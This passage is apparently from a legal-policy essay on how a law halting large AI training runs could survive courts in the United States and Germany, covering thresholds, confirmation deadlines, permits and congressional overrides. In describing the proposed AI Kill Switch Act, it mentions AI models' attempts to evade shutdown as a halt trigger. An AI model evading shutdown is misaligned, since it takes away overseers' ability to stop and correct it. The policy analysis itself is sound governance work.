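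The Bundestag approved the agreement again on November 26, 2020, and the Bundesrat did so on December 18. New complaints followed. On January 13, 2021, the federal president promised not to sign the act until the Court had decided the main case, so the complainants got their delay without an interim order. The Court rejected their requests for such an order on June 23.

Litigation and the second vote had by then taken more than four years, and the remaining delay had other causes. Bird & Bird's *Finally a green light for the start of the UPC* said the June ruling removed the most important obstacle, but the participating countries still had to set up the court. Germany ratified on February 17, 2023, and the court opened on June 1 (Unified Patent Court, 2023), more than six years after the Bundestag first voted.

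The other countries also had to wait, because the agreement could not enter into force without Germany. If an AI treaty required German ratification, a single complaint to Germany's Constitutional Court could likewise keep it from binding laboratories in California. A treaty that began with only the United States and China would avoid this problem.

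## How could a halt law be written to survive a challenge, and what would that cost?

A halt law would be safest in court if the legislature set both the ban and the threshold itself, a national institute did the measuring, and an official with the power to refuse had to confirm the result within days. The drawbacks are that the threshold would go out of date, foreign governments might distrust the institute, and the official might refuse. A legislature could instead ban large training runs from the start and give others only the power to lift the ban. That law would be easier to defend in court but much harder to pass.

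### A threshold in the statute

Setting a numerical threshold in the statute answers both the American objection that Congress gave no guidance and the German objection that parliament approved open-ended powers. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal included a strict version in a bill they introduced in the U.S. Congress in September 2025. The bill would put advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, through a federal testing program. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution, which must pass both houses and go to the president as a bill does.

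That leaves almost nothing to object to, but changing the number could take months. Better training methods keep reducing the computing power a given capability requires, so a fixed figure lets through more capable models every year. Scholefield and colleagues cite two researchers, Heim and Koessler, who think such thresholds may need revising every couple of months. Congress could let an official move the figure within limits:

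> If improved methods allow equally capable models to use less computing power, the Secretary may by rule lower this threshold, but not below $10^{25}$ FLOP.

This still takes some weeks of rulemaking, but it gives the official a standard and a minimum requirement. German judges accepted something similar when they let the government update the vaccination rules by ordinance.

Choosing what triggers the halt is harder, because the easiest events to measure tend to come late. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would let the homeland security secretary order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the triggers include conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. A court could apply those figures easily, but only after the harm had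 occurred. The bill also lists attempts to evade shutdown, which would probably come earlier but take more judgment to identify.

Test scores can also come earlier. But Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues also cite, argues that a model can pass a test for a dangerous capability without being dangerous. He recommends more convincing tests, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with the model's help. A judge would find such a trial persuasive, but it would take far longer than asking a model a set of questions.

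### An official who must confirm within days

If a foreign agency's report starts the halt directly, no American official has the final say. The statute can supply one:

> Within five days of receiving the Agency's report, the Secretary shall confirm it, or reject it and publish reasons. If the Secretary does neither, the report takes effect on the sixth day.

The last sentence keeps an idle or overworked department from blocking the halt by accident. The telephone fund has a similar rule, which the Supreme Court accepted because the commission could change the figure. The secretary must therefore have real power to reject a report. A secretary who had to confirm every genuine report would be much like the attorney general under the Controlled Substances Act, and courts have never seriously tested that provision.

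A drafter might also want companies to stop during the five days. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning in the horseracing case, this would raise the objection again, since companies would have to obey before any official had decided. The drafter could limit the risk by having the statute itself impose the five-day pause at a fixed test score, so that the Agency would not decide whether companies paused or for how long.

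The remedy therefore delays the halt by up to five days and makes it less certain, because the secretary may refuse. A lawsuit to force a decision would take longer than the deadline, so the rule for what happens if the secretary doesn't decide is more useful than any right to sue.

### A national institute that takes foreign advice

The telephone case also shows how to use outside experts. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* summarizes the holding as resting partly on the commission's use of a private company "only for non-binding advice". A halt law could give foreign institutes the same role:

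> CAISI shall report whether a model has reached the passing score. It shall first consider any results from the institutes listed in Schedule 2, and shall explain in writing any departure from them.

This removes nearly all the objections that apply only to foreign bodies, in both Germany and the United States. It need not take longer, because only one institute has to finish.

A law written this way would weaken the treaty, because each government would judge its own companies. Neither the United States nor China is likely to trust the other to report a result that would stop its own leading laboratory. Even honest institutes could get different scores because they test differently, so a halt might begin in one country and not in the other. A treaty could reduce these differences by specifying the test procedure in detail, but the procedure would go out of date, as a threshold does.

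### Explicit text, penalties and a fallback

A statute that forbids training in plain words should satisfy the major questions doctrine and the demand for clear language in *Medellín*. It also helps satisfy the German rule that the law must define an offense before anyone can go to prison for it. But *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* treats clear-statement rules as a way of making delegations harder to pass, and members of Congress who might accept the phrase "appropriate measures" would have to vote for an explicit ban.

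Penalties in the current bills range from fines to prison. Hawley and Blumenthal propose at least $1 million for each day of a violation, and the Kill Switch Act allows up to $20 million. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would send people to prison for up to 20 years. Fines are the safer choice in Germany, but they may not deter developers. A hundred-day training run would lead to $100 million in fines at $1 million a day. The Kill Switch Act generally covers only models that used at least $100 million worth of computing power, so a developer might be willing to pay the fines.

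The statute should also provide for losing in court. The opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* shows how an ordinary severability clause works. The immigration statute in that case said that if one provision was invalid, the rest would survive, so the Court removed the House's veto over deportation decisions and left the attorney general's power in place. For a halt that is not enough, because a ban whose trigger has gone never begins. A second clause could name a substitute:

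> If a court holds that the Agency's report cannot begin the halt, a report by the Secretary on the same test shall begin it.

Congress included a fallback procedure in a deficit-reduction law of 1985, and it took effect the next year when the Supreme Court struck down the comptroller general's role. Such a clause adds no delay, although judges may be more willing to strike down the main trigger if they know another is available.

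### Reasons that follow the decision

The bond-purchase judgment turned on reasons the European Central Bank had not given. American judges also need to know why a delegate acted. In *Chadha* the Court explained that agencies need not return to Congress for each decision partly because courts can check whether they have kept within the statute. A drafter can require reasons without delaying the start:

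> A determination has effect for fourteen days. It continues only if the Agency has by then published its evidence of danger, the milder measures it considered, and the expected costs of the halt.

Fourteen days is tight, given that the central bank needed about a month to produce its reasons for a program it had run for years. An AI agency would have to prepare most of its assessment before the emergency and put any details of dangerous capabilities in a secret annex for governments. A long assessment also gives company lawyers more to challenge, but in Germany at least, giving no reasons would be riskier.

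### A vote that parliament controls

In the CETA case, German judges were satisfied once Germany had a veto over the trade committee. Parliament could go further and control how the German delegate to an AI council votes, as the Responsibility for Integration Act does for EU ministers:

> The German member may vote to lower a threshold only after the Bundestag has approved the proposal. Otherwise the member must vote against it.

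This remedy slows decisions more than any other. It protects parliament only if Germany has a seat and its vote can block the decision, and other countries would presumably demand the same. A council that could otherwise act in 24 hours would have to wait for several parliaments. The Bundestag also cannot easily delegate the vote to a small committee. In 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court mostly struck down a nine-member panel for urgent euro rescue decisions because the panel shut out the Bundestag's other members. The court let the panel act only on bond purchases that had to stay secret.

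Congress often instructs American delegates at international banks how to vote, and presidents often object that this interferes with diplomacy. A halt law could avoid that dispute by leaving the delegate free to vote either way and providing that "a change to the threshold applies in the United States only if the American member voted for it." *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* argues that a delegation to a body in which the United States holds a veto does not even arguably reduce its sovereignty. The council could still move quickly, but the United States could exempt its own companies, which matter most, by voting no.

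### Exit and expiry

The Lisbon judgment requires a transfer of power to be revocable in principle. In the tariff case, Chief Justice Roberts pointed to the time limits in older trade laws. *Chadha* lists "durational limits on authorizations" among Congress's ordinary ways to control the bodies it creates. The opinion quotes James Madison, who expected in 1787 that Congress would put time limits on doubtful laws, so that they would need renewal instead of repeal. The Hawley-Blumenthal program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

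A halt law needs one limit for each halt and another for the power to start one:

> A halt ends after 180 days unless the Agency again reports a score above the threshold and the Secretary confirms it. This Act expires seven years after enactment.

The first limit would keep a halt from running indefinitely, but a company can keep its chips and staff ready and wait out the 180 days. The second limit worries treaty partners, who can't rely on a promise that may lapse in year seven.

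An exit clause has the same disadvantage. According to the 2012 note, letting a country bind itself is in some tension with letting it keep control, but both can be valuable in moderation. A long notice period is a sensible compromise. The German judges accepted EU membership even though a departing state may have to wait two years, and a similar period in an AI treaty would stop a government from leaving in the week a halt began.

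### Banning first and permitting later

All the remedies so far leave training legal until someone acts. A legislature can reverse this default:

> No person may train a model using more than $10^{26}$ FLOP without a permit. The Secretary may issue one only after the Agency reports that the model has passed the safety tests in Schedule 1.

The legislature now imposes the whole burden itself, and the outside body can only help remove it. American courts have sometimes given weight to that difference. In 1912 the Supreme Court struck down a Richmond ordinance that let two thirds of the owners on a street decide how far back everyone had to build. Five years later it upheld a Chicago ordinance that banned billboards on residential blocks unless most of the owners consented. The justices stressed that the Richmond owners could impose a restriction rather than only lift one, as in Chicago.

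These cases were about cities and neighbors, and a third, from 1928, shows the idea's limits. Seattle allowed a home for the elderly poor only if enough of its neighbors agreed. The Court struck that down because the home did no evident harm and the neighbors could refuse for any reason. So a reversed default would need evidence that large training runs are dangerous now, and a standard for granting permits. If a foreign agency could withhold its report for any reason, it would still in practice decide who may train.

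The reversed default also changes what a company gains by suing. If a court strikes down the trigger of a dormant halt, the company can keep training. But if the court strikes down the foreign agency's role in granting permits, the ban probably survives, and the company is left with no way to get a permit. Under *Chadha*, courts presume that the rest of a statute stands if it is "fully operative as a law".

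German lawyers call this design a prohibition subject to permission, and reactor licensing works the same way. Parliament has clearly made the essential decision itself. Proportionality would be harder to establish, because the ban restricts companies before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous. The lenient standard of evidence in the emergency brake ruling would help.

Permits are also difficult in practice because someone has to conclude that a model is safe. The UK's AI safety institute, which Scholefield and colleagues quote, said in 2024 that its tests could not certify this. Until better evidence exists, an honest agency might never recommend a permit. Some would welcome that. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed their own AI treaty, think developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety.

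Several current proposals already ban first:

- The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would stop the construction of large AI data centers until Congress passes new safeguards and expressly ends the moratorium. It delegates nothing, so it raises no delegation problem.
- Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has working rules. An expert board would only advise that agency.
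- The draft treaty with the 15-member Executive Council lets two thirds of the Council authorize exceptions to its training ban, for instance for medical technology.

### What the reversed default does to the politics

If-then commitments were attractive because people who expect different timelines could agree on them. A reversed default loses that advantage, because legislators have to vote for a ban now, on present evidence, and answer to the companies it stops.

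Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his bill with Casar, but Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considered it unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump could veto the bill, and in September he repeated his opposition to what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

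The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, backs the Kill Switch Act. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the group praised Sanders and Casar but did not endorse their ban, and that its chief executive asked for "a more measured approach". Casar told reporters that others, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. A dormant halt could meet that objection by taking effect only after other countries have ratified such an agreement.

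If a ban did pass, it would stay in place even if an official missed a deadline, a council deadlocked or Congress was divided. Under a dormant halt, any of these would let training continue. Lobbying would shift to the permits, and a government that issued them freely could make the ban ineffective without repealing it.

### Overruling a halt

Legislators might accept an automatic halt more readily if they could end one they disliked. In the United States, *Chadha* prevents either house of Congress from ending one alone. Congress "must abide by its delegation of authority" until it changes the law. By the same reasoning, both houses together cannot end a halt with a resolution that never goes to the president.

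Congress could require its own approval for each halt, but similar requirements worked badly for deportations. Before 1940, Congress had to pass a private bill for every person it wanted to spare from deportation, and the House once spent five and a half hours on four such bills without settling any. From 1948, both houses had to approve each suspension of deportation, which a House committee called unworkable after a year. Halts would be rarer than deportations, so volume would not be the problem, but even one urgent bill can stall.

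*Chadha* expressly allows a "report and wait" rule, under which a measure takes effect after a fixed period unless Congress passes a law to stop it. The best-known example is a 1990 act on closing military bases. Few members of Congress would vote to close a base in their own state or district, so the act had an expert commission list the bases to close. Once the president had approved the list and sent it to Congress, the closures went ahead unless a joint resolution of disapproval became law within 45 days.

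The U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* reprints the procedure. The resolution has fixed wording that cannot be amended, and debate lasts at most two hours. If the committee in charge has not reported it within 20 days, it leaves the committee automatically. The Congressional Research Service (2005) explains that these rules should prevent a committee from blocking the resolution, but they do not make it likely to pass. Representative Ray LaHood introduced such a resolution in September 2005, five days after President Bush submitted a list. The committee recommended against it, according to the U.S. House of Representatives, and the House voted it down. No such resolution has become law, partly because a president who has just approved a list would presumably veto it.

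Base closure is a limited precedent for a halt because the bases belonged to the government, the commissioners were American, and the president approved the list. Waiting 45 days, not counting long recesses, would also be far too slow. A halt law could instead start the halt as soon as the secretary confirms it, then guarantee Congress a vote within 45 days on ending it. This would not delay the halt. It would also give Congress no new power, since Congress can always pass a law, and either house can change its fast-track rules at any time. But the vote would answer the complaint that nobody in Congress has to take responsibility for a particular halt.

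Germany has no equivalent of *Chadha*, and a statute can attach legal consequences to a simple vote of the Bundestag. During the pandemic, special powers took effect when the Bundestag declared an epidemic emergency, and from March 2021 the declaration lapsed after three months unless the Bundestag renewed it. A halt could work the same way, with the Bundestag voting within days to confirm or end it.

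### Repealing the commitment

No override procedure makes a halt permanent, because a legislature can't stop a later one from repealing its laws. In the United States, a later statute can override even a treaty. In 1888 Congress barred Chinese laborers from returning to the country, although treaties with China protected their right to do so. The Supreme Court upheld the law the next year, reasoning that when a statute and a treaty conflict, American courts must apply the later one. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a similar position in December 2015, when it let the Bundestag depart from a tax treaty with Turkey by ordinary statute. In both countries, the state would still be in breach of its obligations to the other parties.

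A halt law is easier to defend in court if Congress can repeal it, but that also makes the American promise to halt less useful to other countries. A president who supported the halt could still veto a repeal, and opponents of the halt would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto.

### Is a short deadline enough?

The changes that would most help a halt law survive in court also restore the domestic decision that an automatic trigger was meant to remove. An official may refuse to confirm, a national institute may treat domestic companies leniently, and a parliament may not vote in time.

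Supporters can reply that a duty to confirm within days keeps most of the halt's speed, and on timing alone they are right. Five days is short compared with the 45 days in the base closure procedure or the months Germany needed to approve one new category of EU crime, and large training runs usually last for weeks or months. Because silence counts as confirmation, the halt also stays in force if nobody responds.

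But dormant duties were also meant to settle the hard decision about whether to halt before anyone was under pressure. A president who thinks a halt would let China take the lead can have it rejected on the first day. A deadline and published reasons make that refusal visible and politically damaging, but they cannot prevent it.

Even an automatic trigger would not guarantee a halt, because someone still has to enforce the ban. After the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, President Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and the app stayed online. Requiring an American official to confirm a halt therefore sacrifices less certainty than it seems to. The same requirement would sacrifice more in Germany, where prosecutors generally have to pursue the crimes they learn of. The emergency brake ruling also makes the requirement less necessary there, at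 least when a German institute reports the score.
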